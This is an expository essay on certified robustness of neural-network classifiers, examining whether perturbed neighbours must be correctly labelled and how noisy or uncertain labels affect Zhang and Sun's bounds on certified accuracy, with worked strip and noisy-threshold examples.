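# Certified robustness and the labels of perturbed inputs: whether neighbours must be correctly labelled, and what that does to the bound

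## Certified robustness and uncertain labels: the background

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as images or emails, into a fixed set of classes. It is certifiably robust at an input if it predicts the correct label there and a mathematical proof shows that it predicts the same label for every other input within a small, stated distance. Researchers developed such proofs because neural networks can change their predictions when an input is altered in a way that a person would not notice.

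The proof shows that the prediction stays the same near the input. It doesn't show that the prediction is right there, because it doesn't use the correct labels of the nearby inputs. Suppose that the correct label of a temperature is "freezing" at 0 °C or below and "not freezing" above it, and that a classifier correctly predicts "not freezing" at 0.2 °C and is certifiably robust there for a distance of 0.5 degrees. It then predicts "not freezing" at every temperature from −0.3 to 0.7 °C. The certificate therefore guarantees that the classifier is wrong at −0.2 °C, where the correct label is "freezing".

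Photographs are less clear-cut, since a change of a few brightness levels rarely turns a picture of one thing into a picture of another. Still, some photographs are ambiguous, and it is unclear what the correct prediction would be for them or for the images around them. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, a paper for the verification conference CAV, studied how such ambiguity affects the best certified accuracy that any classifier could reach. They found that the effect depends on whether the nearby predictions have to be correct or only unchanged.

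### Vicinities and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function h that maps each input x to one label from a finite set. A neural network does this by computing a score for every class and predicting the class with the highest score. Inputs and their labels come in pairs (x, y) from a data distribution, which determines how often each pair occurs. A test set is a finite sample of these pairs, and ordinary accuracy is the fraction of pairs in it for which h(x) = y.

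"Near" needs a distance d and a limit ε. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, describe the usual choices for images. The ℓ1 distance adds up the changes to all the pixel values, the ℓ2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value. For text, a natural choice is the number of edits. The vicinity of x is the set of all inputs within the limit:

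V(x) = { x′ : d(x, x′) ≤ ε }

The input x is the centre of its vicinity, and every member of the vicinity is a neighbour, including x itself at distance zero. If the input is a single number and ε = 0.5, the vicinity of 2 is the interval from 1.5 to 2.5. For images, the vicinity is enormous even when ε is tiny. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 values. If each value can move up or down by at most two of its 255 brightness steps, the vicinity holds as many as 5 to the power of 3,072 distinct images, a number with more than 2,000 digits. That is too many to test one at a time, and nobody has labelled them.

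Interest in these sets grew after Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a "hardly perceptible perturbation" could make a network misclassify an image. They found the perturbation by maximising the network's prediction error, and it could also mislead a different network that they had trained on another part of the data. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with two pictures of a panda that look identical. The network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies the second.

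Zhang and Sun start with a centre x with label y that the classifier gets right, so that h(x) = y. They define an adversarial example as a similar input x′ that the classifier gets wrong, which they write as h(x′) ≠ y. The formula does not quite match the words, because getting x′ wrong would ordinarily mean missing the correct label of x′, whereas y is the label of x. This makes no difference for the panda, because the altered picture still shows a panda, but it matters for the temperatures. A classifier that switches at exactly 0 °C never makes a mistake, yet by the formula it has an adversarial example at −0.2 °C when the centre is 0.2 °C and ε is 0.5.

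### What a verifier proves

One way to test a classifier's robustness is to attack it by searching near an input for an adversarial example. A successful attack shows that the classifier is not robust at that input, but a failed one is inconclusive because a better search might succeed. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that stronger attacks broke most of the heuristic defences proposed up to that time.

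A verifier is an algorithm that looks for a proof instead. It takes four things: the classifier, the centre x, the label y of the centre, and ε. Li and colleagues write its task as a minimisation. Let f_k(x′) be the network's score for class k at the neighbour x′. For each wrong class k, the quantity of interest is the smallest lead that y has over k anywhere in the vicinity:

M(y, k) = minimum over x′ in V(x) of [ f_y(x′) − f_k(x′) ]

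If M(y, k) is positive for every k other than y, then y has the highest score throughout the vicinity, so the classifier predicts y at every neighbour.

A complete verifier solves this problem exactly, so when it returns "not verified", an adversarial example exists. An incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the true minimum and certifies the input if that bound is positive. When it returns "not verified", the classifier may not be robust at that input, or the bound may only have been too loose.

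Bounds can easily be loose, even in simple cases. Suppose the one-number input again has centre 2 and ε = 0.5, and that the correct class scores 2x and the other class scores 2x − 1. The correct class always leads by 1. One simple kind of incomplete verifier tracks only the range of each quantity. For x between 1.5 and 2.5, the first score lies between 3 and 5 and the second between 2 and 4, so the lowest lead compatible with those ranges is 3 − 4 = −1. The verifier returns "not verified" although the prediction never changes, because the ranges don't record that both scores depend on the same x.

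Complete verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm handles every network in a time that grows only polynomially with the network's size. As of 2019, according to Cohen and colleagues, no exact method had scaled beyond networks of about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes on the way to its scores). Researchers therefore accept incomplete verifiers, which handle larger networks but certify fewer of the inputs that are robust.

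Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the verifier certifies. A misclassified input never counts, because its vicinity includes the input itself. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, an attack fails to find an adversarial example for 700 of those, and a verifier certifies 600. Ordinary accuracy is 90% and certified robust accuracy is 60%. The true share of robust inputs is between 60% and 70%, because the verifier may fail to certify some robust inputs and the attack may miss some adversarial examples.

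These bounds concern only the property that the prediction is correct at the centre and unchanged around it. A tighter verifier would bring the 60% closer to the true figure for that property, but it would add no information about whether the predictions at the neighbours match the neighbours' own labels.

Developers can also build the verifier into training, so that the network learns to have a provable lead around each training example. This is called certified training. According to Zhang and Sun, it often lowers ordinary accuracy considerably, and years of work on better methods have not removed the loss. They asked whether the loss comes from insufficient optimisation or from a limit that no method could pass.

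Randomised smoothing, another certification method, builds a smoothed classifier from an existing network. The smoothed classifier predicts whichever class the network most often assigns to copies of x with random Gaussian noise added. The larger that majority, the larger the ℓ2 radius within which the smoothed classifier's prediction provably stays the same. Cohen and colleagues estimate the majority from samples, so their certificate holds with high probability (at least 99.9% in most of their experiments). To report certified accuracy at a given radius, they count the test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and certifies to at least that radius. Here too, the only known label used in the calculation is that of the centre.

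Using one label per vicinity is practical. A test set has exactly one label for each image, so laboratories can compute certified robust accuracy from an ordinary benchmark. A measure that needed the correct label of every neighbour would require information that no benchmark contains.

### Inputs with more than one possible label

Every temperature in the opening example had one correct label, but a real input may not. Zhang and Sun print a photograph of an animal that looks like a cat and could equally be a dog seen from behind. The animal was one or the other, but taking the picture lost the information needed to tell which, so either animal could have produced the same picture.

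The posterior describes this situation. It is the probability of each label given the input, written p(k | x) for class k, and Bayes' theorem gives it as

p(k | x) = p(x | k) P(k) / p(x)

where P(k) is how common class k is overall, p(x | k) is how densely the examples of class k lie at x, and p(x) is the density of all examples there. If classes A and B are equally common and examples of A lie nine times as densely at x as examples of B, the posterior at x is 90% for A and 10% for B.

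No classifier can do better than 10% error at such an input. Always predicting A is wrong whenever the label turns out to be B, which happens 10% of the time, and always predicting B is wrong 90% of the time. Mixing the two does not help: a classifier that predicted A at random in 90% of cases would be wrong in 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of them. The best policy is to predict the most probable label, the Bayes label, every time. Averaged over the whole distribution, the error that remains under this policy is the Bayes error:

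β = average over x of [ 1 − max over k of p(k | x) ]

The Bayes error of a data distribution is the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach on it, regardless of architecture or amount of training data.

An uncertain input is one at which more than one label has positive probability. The share of uncertain inputs can be much larger than the Bayes error. If one input in five has a 90/10 posterior and the rest have a single certain label, the share of uncertain inputs is 20%, but the Bayes error is 0.2 × 0.1 = 2%. The share counts a 99/1 input the same as a 50/50 input, whereas the Bayes error gives the 99/1 input little weight. This matters for certified accuracy because Zhang and Sun's limit for classifiers that must be correct at every neighbour depends on whether inputs are uncertain, not on how uncertain they are.

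It is hard to say how common uncertain inputs are in practice. A typical test set contains each image once, with one label, so its Bayes error, taken at face value, is zero. Researchers therefore have to estimate the posterior, either by modelling the density of each class in the input space or by asking several people to label the same image. As evidence that the problem is real, Zhang and Sun cite a relabelling of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, in which human annotators left more than a third of the images without a fixed label. This result is suggestive, but annotators also disagree through haste or carelessness, so a split vote does not prove that the image itself is ambiguous.

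### Who separated correct neighbours from unchanged ones

Zhang and Sun stressed the distinction between consistent and correct predictions for certified accuracy. They observe that existing evaluations check whether the prediction is correct at the centre and consistent around it, but not whether it is correct for the neighbours. They attribute this to practicality, since a neighbour's true label is often unknown. They also reject treating the two properties as one, because a neighbour can share the centre's correct prediction and still be misclassified. They then derive separate upper bounds for certified accuracy with and without the requirement that neighbours be correctly classified.

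Learning theorists had made this distinction several years earlier, for robustness in general. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, classified existing definitions by what they compare a neighbour's prediction with: the prediction at the centre, the centre's true label or the neighbour's own true label. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, contrasted a "constant in the ball" definition, which uses the centre's label throughout, with an "exact in the ball" definition, which uses each neighbour's own label. Both groups preferred to judge each neighbour by its own label. However, *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (2022) describes the constant version as the more widely used of the two, and *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*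 (2023) calls it much better understood.

In these theoretical papers, a target function gives each input exactly one true label, though a neighbour's label may differ from the centre's, as at −0.2 °C. Zhang and Sun allow the label itself to be uncertain, so a neighbour with a 90/10 posterior has no single label for a prediction to match.

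## What each definition demands of the points around an input

Researchers use "robust" for several conditions, which differ in what the prediction at a neighbour must match. They are easiest to compare when labels contain no noise, so that every input x has exactly one true label, c(x).

A classifier h is stable at a centre x if it gives a single prediction throughout the vicinity, right or wrong:

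h(x′) = h(x) for every x′ in V(x)

It meets the standard definition if that single prediction is also the true label of the centre:

h(x′) = c(x) for every x′ in V(x)

This is the property that a verifier proves.

The ground-truth definition replaces the centre's label with the neighbour's own:

h(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in V(x)

Under this condition the prediction may change within the vicinity, and it has to change wherever the true label does.

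The neighbour-correct definition combines the last two:

h(x′) = c(x) and h(x′) = c(x′) for every x′ in V(x)

Both equations can hold only if c(x′) = c(x) throughout the vicinity. If any neighbour's true label differs from the centre's, no classifier can meet the neighbour-correct definition there. For example, at 0.2 °C, with a neighbour at −0.2 °C, a classifier that predicts "not freezing" throughout the vicinity meets the standard definition and a perfect thermometer meets the ground-truth definition, but no classifier meets both.

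If the true label does not change within the vicinity, c(x) and c(x′) are the same, and the standard, ground-truth and neighbour-correct definitions coincide. Diochnos and colleagues call this assumption "truth proximity". In general, any classifier's scores under the three definitions differ by no more than the share of inputs that have a neighbour with a different true label.

### The strip example

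Suppose inputs are numbers spread evenly between −10 and 10. The true label is 1 from −0.5 to 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. Let ε be 0.5. One classifier is the true rule, and another predicts 0 for every input. The table shows the share of inputs at which each classifier meets each condition.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Stability | Standard | Ground-truth | Neighbour-correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
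| Always 0 | 95% | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| True rule | 100% | 90% | 90% | 100% | 90% |

The strip covers 1 of the 20 units of length, so it contains 5% of the inputs. Another 5% lie outside the strip but within 0.5 of its edges. The remaining 90% are farther away, so their vicinities contain no part of the strip. Both classifiers meet every condition at those inputs, so all the differences in the table come from centres between −1 and 1.

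The always-0 classifier never changes its prediction, so its stability is 100%. It scores 95% under the standard definition, because it fails only at centres in the strip. Under the ground-truth definition it scores 90%, because it also fails at centres just outside the strip, whose vicinities contain inputs with label 1.

The true rule is correct everywhere, so it scores 100% under the ground-truth definition. But its prediction changes at −0.5 and 0.5, and every centre between −1 and 1 has one of those edges in its vicinity, except 0, whose vicinity is exactly the strip. That single point does not affect the percentages. The true rule is therefore unstable at 10% of inputs and fails the standard definition at each of those inputs.

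So under the standard definition, the always-0 classifier scores higher than the true rule (95% versus 90%), even though it misclassifies every member of class 1. The true rule scores higher under the ground-truth definition, and the two tie under the neighbour-correct definition.

The wrong predictions that the standard definition allows are in the vicinities of centres between 0.5 and 1 and between −1 and −0.5. For example, the neighbours of the centre 0.8 run from 0.3 to 1.3. The always-0 classifier labels them all 0, which is also the centre's true label, so a verifier would correctly certify this input. But the neighbours from 0.3 to 0.5 have the true label 1, so one fifth of the certified vicinity is misclassified. Averaged over all centres in these two ranges, errors make up a quarter of the vicinity.

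The tie in the last column has a different cause. No classifier can exceed 90% under the neighbour-correct definition, because 10% of centres have a neighbour with a different label. Without noise, the true rule reaches this maximum. The always-0 classifier does too, because all its errors are inside the strip, and any vicinity that includes part of the strip fails for every classifier. Any classifier that is right everywhere outside the strip would score 90%, whatever it predicted inside. The neighbour-correct definition never accepts a vicinity that contains an error, but here it would take ordinary accuracy to distinguish a perfect classifier from one that ignores a whole class.

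The ranking under the standard definition depends on the width of the strip. The true rule fails at centres within 0.5 of either edge, on both sides, which make up 10% of the inputs for any strip at least as wide as this one. The always-0 classifier fails at centres inside the strip, so it scores higher than the true rule only when the strip is narrower than 4ε, which is 2 units here. If the strip ran from −2 to 2, the always-0 classifier would score 80% and the true rule 90%. The standard definition therefore favours constant predictions only where a class occupies a region that is small compared with the permitted perturbation.

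The contrast grows with ε. With ε = 2, the true rule's score under the standard definition falls to 75%, while the always-0 classifier stays at 95%. With ε = 20, every vicinity contains every input. Under the standard definition, the always-0 classifier still scores 95% and the true rule scores 0%. Under the ground-truth definition, the true rule scores 100% and the always-0 classifier scores 0%. Under the neighbour-correct definition, every classifier scores 0%. The thesis *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* notes more generally that once the vicinity covers the whole space, the best classifier is a constant function under the standard definition and the true rule under the ground-truth definition.

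### Zhang and Sun's two formulas

Zhang and Sun write the standard definition as their Formula 2:

¬∃ x′ ∈ X : d(x, x′) ≤ ε ∧ h(x′) ≠ y

Here X is the set of all possible inputs, and y is the label of the centre. In words, no input within ε of x receives a prediction other than y. Their definition of robustness says that a classifier is robust at x "only if" this holds, which makes Formula 2 a necessary condition and leaves room for others. They add the other condition later, as Formula 19:

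¬∃ (x′, y′) ∈ X × Y : p(x′, y′) > 0 ∧ d(x, x′) < ε ∧ h(x′) ≠ y′

Y is the set of labels, and p(x′, y′) is the density of the data distribution at input x′ with label y′. In words, the prediction matches the label of every example that can occur near x. Zhang and Sun define robustness as satisfying both Formula 2 and Formula 19, which is the neighbour-correct definition.

With noise-free labels, Formula 19 is nearly the ground-truth definition, with two small differences. The first is that it applies only to inputs that can occur. In the strip example, the vicinity of 9.8 extends to 10.3, although no input above 10 occurs. Between 10 and 10.3, Formula 2 still requires the prediction 0, while Formula 19 allows any prediction. This could matter for adversarial images, since an attacker may well produce a pattern of pixels that no camera would. If such an image has zero density, a classifier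 that mislabels it violates Formula 2 but not Formula 19.

The other difference is that Formula 19 uses "<" where Formula 2 uses "≤". This rarely matters for continuous inputs, because neighbours at a distance of exactly ε usually have zero probability. But digital images have discrete brightness values. If ε is two brightness steps, the strict sign excludes every image in which some value has changed by two steps, so each value can take only three settings instead of five. Zhang and Sun do not discuss the difference, and their argument does not seem to depend on it.

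Formula 19 does not by itself make robustness unattainable wherever a neighbour's true label differs from the centre's, although they say it does. In the strip example, the true rule satisfies Formula 19 at 0.8, where the labels in the vicinity differ, because it gets each of them right. The centre becomes impossible to pass only when Formula 2 also requires a constant prediction. Adding Formula 19 to the standard definition looks like a demand for more correctness, but it produces the same requirement as adding Formula 2 to the ground-truth definition, which penalises a classifier that makes no mistakes.

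In an appendix, Zhang and Sun distinguish three viewpoints on robustness:

- general correctness and consistency within the vicinity, which is the neighbour-correct definition;
- consistency within the vicinity with the centre correctly predicted, which is the standard definition;
- consistency alone, where true labels play no part.

They study only the first two. They discard consistency alone because a classifier that always predicts the same class is perfectly consistent, yet its accuracy can be as low as one divided by the number of classes, which is 10% for ten equally common classes. Accuracy can be even lower when classes are unequal. In the strip example, a classifier that always predicts 1 has a stability of 100% and an accuracy of 5%.

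This is a good reason not to use stability as the only measure. But it also partly applies to the standard definition, which gives a constant classifier full credit for every centre it labels correctly. Requiring a correct centre limits the always-1 classifier to a score of at most 5%, but the always-0 classifier can still beat the true rule.

The same appendix argues against treating the standard definition as if it guaranteed correct neighbours. If it did so at every centre, every input would share its true label with everything within ε. The label would then stay the same over twenty steps of 0.5 from 0 to 10, but the label at 0 is 1 and the label at 10 is 0. By the same reasoning, all inputs in any connected space would have the same label, and there would be nothing to classify.

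The argument shows that the guarantee must fail somewhere, but not at which centre. It also assumes an unbroken chain of labelled inputs from one class to the other. If a gap wider than ε separates the classes, and only inputs that can occur have labels, then no vicinity contains labelled inputs from both classes, so a correct, stable prediction is right for every labelled neighbour.

### How earlier work defined robustness

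The table matches the learning theorists' names for these conditions with Zhang and Sun's.

| Condition | The prediction at x′ must equal | Diochnos and colleagues | Gourdeau and colleagues | Zhang and Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | h(x) | prediction change | – | consistency alone |
| Standard | c(x) | corrupted instance | constant in the ball | Formula 2 |
| Ground-truth | c(x′) | error region | exact in the ball | Formula 19, nearly |
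| Neighbour-correct | c(x) and c(x′) | – | – | Formulas 2 and 19 |

In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) measured robustness by stability alone, as the average size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's prediction. They pointed out that this measure does not depend on the true labels. In a footnote, they contrasted it with the measure of Szegedy and his coauthors, the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The two measures differ on an input that the classifier already gets wrong, which needs no perturbation to be misclassified but may need a large one to change the prediction.

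In another footnote, Fawzi and colleagues note that a constant classifier is robust but inaccurate. Zhang and Sun later used this point to discard stability. The main example from Fawzi and colleagues is a classifier that is accurate but unstable. Images of one class contain a vertical line and are very slightly brighter overall, while images of the other contain a horizontal line and are very slightly darker. A linear classifier can reach perfect accuracy by adding up the brightness of all the pixels and ignoring the line. A barely perceptible change in brightness then reverses its prediction, although the line has not moved.

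Formal verification researchers mostly adopted the standard definition, although their wording often also fits the ground-truth one. In *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) describe the aim as proving that small perturbations to a correctly classified input cannot cause it to be misclassified. Read literally, "misclassified" could refer to the true label of the perturbed input, which verifiers do not use.

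Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to bring these formulations into one framework. They treat an adversarial example as an input that satisfies three constraints. It must belong to a set of admissible inputs, be close enough to the centre, and make the classifier behave as the attacker wants. They then sorted about twenty attacks and verifiers by these constraints. The third varies a good deal, since some attackers want one particular wrong label, others any change of prediction, and others a large training loss. In one case the goal is to make a larger system that contains the classifier violate its own specification. The framework could also express a comparison between the prediction and the perturbed input's own label, but none of the surveyed methods used one.

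Diochnos and colleagues had already shown how much this choice can matter, using inputs made of random bits. Their true rules and classifiers are conjunctions, which output 1 only if all the bits on a certain list are 1. Suppose the true rule's list has 3 bits and the classifier's has 100. The classifier outputs 0 for practically every input. To change the output to 1, an attacker has to turn every 0 on the classifier's list into a 1, which takes about 50 flips on average. The classifier therefore looks very robust by the prediction-change measure.

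However, the attacker can cause an error by changing the true label and leaving the prediction alone. Setting the 3 bits on the true rule's list to 1 takes at most 3 flips and makes the correct output 1, while the classifier still outputs 0. Diochnos and colleagues proved that changing the prediction takes |h|/2 + 2^(−|h|) flips on average, where |h| is the length of the classifier's list. Reaching an error takes an average of at most one flip more than the length of the shorter list, unless the classifier equals the true rule and no error exists. If the classifier's list has 100 bits and the true rule's has 3, the averages are about 50 flips to change the prediction and at most 4 to reach an error. The corrupted-instance measure also grows with the length of the classifier's list, so it too makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

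As in the strip example, but on a larger scale, a classifier that nearly always gives the same answer seems robust until someone checks whether that answer is correct. Diochnos and colleagues add that this situation is not contrived, because Find-S, a textbook algorithm for learning conjunctions, often produces a list much longer than the true one.

Gourdeau and colleagues gave an example in which the true rule fails the standard definition at every input but meets the ground-truth definition at every input. The label records whether a chosen group of bits contains an odd or an even number of ones. Flipping any bit in the group changes the label, so every input has a neighbour with the opposite label even if the attacker may flip only one bit. They also noted that neither definition is stricter overall, since a classifier can have no failures under the standard definition and some under the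 ground-truth one. A later paper, *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022), calls the two definitions "in some respects contradictory". It suggests the standard definition for problems where a wide margin separates the classes, and the ground-truth definition where many inputs lie near the boundary.

If two inputs with different labels are less than 2ε apart, the point halfway between them is a neighbour of both. The standard definition would require the classifier to give that point both labels, so the classifier must fail for at least one of the two inputs. *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) accordingly states that no classifier, even a perfect one, can avoid all failures under the standard definition unless the classes are at least 2ε apart. Most of the paper concerns a single family of definitions, in which a moved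 input keeps its original label. It compares several mathematical descriptions of how an attacker may move inputs and finds conditions under which they give the same risk.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2018) objected that the standard definition assumes the label stays the same near x and penalises any classifier that responds to a real change. They proposed counting a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after it. The classifier under test must also agree with the reference at x and disagree with it after the perturbation. If the two already disagree at x, ordinary accuracy counts the error.

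With two classes, this is close to the reverse of the neighbour-correct definition, which counts a prediction at x′ against the classifier if it differs from either c(x) or c(x′). Suggala and colleagues count it only if it differs from both. Under their definition, neither classifier in the strip example has any adversarial failures, because the true rule's predictions change only where the reference label does and the always-0 classifier's predictions never change. The two classifiers differ only in the always-0 classifier's 5% of ordinary errors.

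Suggala and colleagues therefore score a classifier by its ordinary error plus λ times its adversarial error, where the developer chooses the weight λ. The true rule scores 0 and the always-0 classifier scores 5%, whatever the weight. Without the condition that the reference label stays the same, the true rule scores λ × 10%, so the always-0 classifier has the lower score once λ exceeds 0.5. More generally, they proved that the most accurate possible classifier also minimises this score, provided that the reference classifier is itself as accurate as possible. If the reference is less accurate, a large λ moves the best-scoring classifier towards the reference's mistakes.

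## Which label of a perturbed input counts as correct

The previous section assumed that every input x has exactly one true label, c(x). When labels contain noise, the "correct" label of a neighbour can mean at least four different things. The same classifier can score anywhere from 0% to 100% depending on which meaning the tester uses.

### Four candidates

The sampled label is the one an input happens to have in the data. If the posterior at the input is 90% for A and 10% for B, the sampled label is usually A and sometimes B. Two copies of the same input can therefore have different labels, in which case no single prediction matches both.

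The true rule is a function that gives each input one label. Any noise enters afterwards, for example when a labeller makes a mistake. This definition requires the input to determine the label. No such rule exists for Zhang and Sun's photograph of an animal that could be a cat or a dog, because two photographs with identical pixels could show different animals.

The Bayes label is the most probable label at the input, so it exists even for ambiguous photographs. It agrees with the true rule when noise is mild, but can otherwise differ from it. If labellers got one kind of image wrong 60% of the time, for example, the Bayes label for those images could be the labellers' mistake. The Bayes label also depends on how common the classes are. Suppose x is nine times as likely under class A as under class B. The Bayes label is A if the classes are equally common, but if B is ten times as common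 as A, the posterior for B is about 53% and the Bayes label becomes B.

The inherited label of a perturbed input is the label of the centre, the input that was perturbed. Diochnos and colleagues describe the corresponding task as finding the original input's true label from a corrupted copy. For example, a spam email is still spam after the spammer deletes the word "just". *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers with a motive, such as people who alter their loan applications because they would otherwise be rejected. The label to recover is the one that the unaltered application deserved.

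Whether the inherited label is correct depends on whether the perturbation changes the object itself or only its measurement. Suppose some water is at 0.2 °C and the classifier receives the number −0.2. If the sensor is faulty, the water is still above freezing, and the inherited label is correct. If the water has cooled, it is below freezing, and the neighbour's own label is correct. The classifier receives the same number in both cases, so it can't be right in both.

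For images, researchers usually assume that the permitted changes are too small to alter the correct label. A later section covers how people label perturbed images.

### Neighbours that natural data never produce

Many images in a vicinity are probably patterns that no camera would record. Such a neighbour has no sampled label, so Formula 19 exempts it. The inherited label always exists, because it depends only on the centre. The Bayes label and the true rule are harder to determine there.

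At an input with zero density, the posterior is undefined because Bayes' theorem divides by zero, and no label is most probable. A classifier can predict any label there without losing ordinary accuracy, so a distribution can have many Bayes classifiers that agree on natural data and disagree elsewhere. Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, choose among them by giving an input outside the data the label of the nearer class region. For example, if class 0 occupies −10 to −2 and class 1 occupies 2 to 10, the input −1 gets label 0. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) instead chooses the most robust of the classifiers that match the Bayes classifier's accuracy. Both choices are sensible conventions, but natural data cannot show that either is correct.

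Suggala and colleagues show how much can depend on the convention. They consider inputs with d coordinates, of which only k vary and the rest are always zero. A linear classifier's weights on the unused coordinates have no effect on natural inputs, so gradient descent leaves them at their random starting values. With high probability, the trained classifier is as accurate as any classifier can be, yet a small perturbation causes an error at 95% or more of inputs. The size of the perturbation needed shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k) as the number of unused coordinates grows.

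These count as errors because the reference classifier ignores the unused coordinates. The trained classifier is also a Bayes classifier, and if it were the reference, it would have no adversarial errors. Ignoring coordinates that never vary is surely the better choice, but the reason comes from outside the data.

The true rule may well assign labels to inputs outside the data, but a learner can't always find them. Gourdeau and colleagues give an example with strings of bits in which the first two bits are always equal. One possible true rule outputs the first bit and another outputs the second. They agree on every natural input, so a learner can't distinguish them from any amount of natural data. An attacker who flips one of the two bits produces an input on which the rules disagree, and any classifier is wrong on that input under one of them. Every classifier therefore fails the ground-truth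 definition on at least half of the inputs under at least one of the two rules.

### Formula 19 counts every possible label

A classifier violates Formula 19 if some nearby pair (x′, y′) has positive density and h(x′) ≠ y′. Suppose x′ has a 90/10 posterior over labels A and B, so that (x′, A) and (x′, B) both have positive density. Whichever label the classifier predicts, the pair with the other label makes it violate the formula. So every classifier, including the Bayes classifier, fails at x′ and at every centre less than ε away from it.

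Zhang and Sun use this argument to prove their first bound for the neighbour-correct definition. The proof needs only one neighbour, the centre itself, and does not depend on the size of the minority probability.

Their explanation of the formula suggests a milder requirement, because they refer to the "ground-truth labels" of nearby inputs, which would ordinarily mean one label for each. But if every input had one label, their first bound would have no uncertain inputs to count. The bound therefore depends on reading "correct" as "equal to every label that could occur". They support this reading with an argument about repeated sampling, which a later section examines.

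### The noisy-threshold example

Suppose inputs x are spread evenly between −10 and 10. The label is 1 when x is above 0 and 0 otherwise, except that each label flips with probability 5%. Let ε be 0.5. The classifier that predicts 1 when x is above 0 is both the true rule and the Bayes classifier, so no classifier is more accurate. The table compares it with a classifier that predicts 1 only when x is above 0.5.

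| Requirement | Switch at 0 | Switch at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 95% | 92.75% |
| Standard definition | 90.25% | 90.25% |
| True rule at every neighbour | 100% | 92.5% |
| True rule at every neighbour, plus stability | 95% | 92.5% |
| Every possible label correct | 0% | 0% |

The classifier that switches at 0 has unstable predictions for centres between −0.5 and 0.5, which make up 5% of the inputs. At the other 95%, its prediction is stable and matches the centre's sampled label 95% of the time, so its score under the standard definition is 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25%. If a prediction is correct whenever it matches the true rule, flipped labels don't matter and the score is 100%. Requiring stability as well excludes the 5% of centres near the switch and lowers the score to 95%. If the prediction has to match every possible label, the score is 0%, because both labels are possible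 at every input.

The last row is 0% for every classifier, including a perfect threshold, a misplaced threshold and a classifier that ignores its input, so the requirement can't help anyone choose between them.

The tie in the second row comes from the inherited label. The classifier that switches at 0.5 mislabels most inputs between 0 and 0.5, which lowers its ordinary accuracy. Its score under the standard definition doesn't drop, because its unstable zone has moved to the centres between 0 and 1, where it is no wider than before and covers all of those mistakes. Any switching point from −0.5 to 0.5 gives 90.25%, so optimising for the standard definition could move the boundary by as much as ε from its proper place.

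The shift is also limited in more general settings. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, prove that in two-class problems the best classifiers against an attacker differ from the Bayes classifier by a distance of at most order ε or √ε, depending on how regular the Bayes classifier is. So when perturbations are small and the family of classifiers is rich enough, aiming for inherited labels need not lead far from the Bayes labels.

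### What happens when ε shrinks to zero

If an attacker can't change the input at all, robustness should require only a correct prediction at the input itself. The robustness score should then equal ordinary accuracy.

The standard definition passes this check. In the noisy-threshold example, the share of unstable centres is ε/10, so the score is (1 − ε/10) × 95%, which is 90.25% at ε = 0.5, 94.05% at ε = 0.1 and 95% at ε = 0. The ground-truth definition also passes when labels are noise-free. Diochnos and colleagues note that their error-region risk becomes the ordinary error when the attacker has no budget.

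The neighbour-correct definition with sampled labels fails. It gives 0% at ε = 0.5, at ε = 0.1 and at any smaller positive ε. At ε = 0 it still gives 0% if the centre counts as its own neighbour. The strict inequality in Formula 19, read literally, leaves no neighbours at ε = 0, so only Formula 2 applies and the score is 95%. This reading helps little, because the score still drops to 0% as soon as ε is positive.

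Formula 19, not the perturbations, brings the score down to 0%. It compares the prediction with every label that might have occurred, and no classifier can match two labels at once. Ordinary accuracy compares each prediction with only one sampled label, which a good classifier matches 95% of the time. One could still defend Formula 19's requirement as a test of whether an input is certain enough for anyone to guarantee its label. That is reasonable to want to know, but it depends on the data, not on the classifier.

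### Using the Bayes label instead

A natural reply is to keep the demand for correct neighbours but judge them by the true rule or the Bayes label. Suggala and colleagues had already worked out a version of this. As the previous section described, they count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier g gives the same label before and after it. Their adversarial risk for a classifier h is

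A(h) = average over x of the maximum of [ 1{h(x′) ≠ g(x)} − 1{h(x) ≠ g(x)} ]

where 1{…} is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The maximum runs over the neighbours x′ in V(x) with g(x′) = g(x). The total score, which should be low, is the ordinary error plus λ × A(h).

Their main theorem covers the case in which g is a Bayes classifier and h may be any function at all. Whatever the value of λ, every classifier with the lowest total score is then a Bayes classifier. The reasoning is short:

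- A(h) is never negative, because the attacker may leave x unchanged, which gives 0.
- A(g) is exactly 0, because g agrees with itself at every neighbour that counts.
- The total score of g is therefore the Bayes error, and no classifier can have a lower ordinary error than that.
- Any classifier that ties with g must also have an ordinary error equal to the Bayes error.

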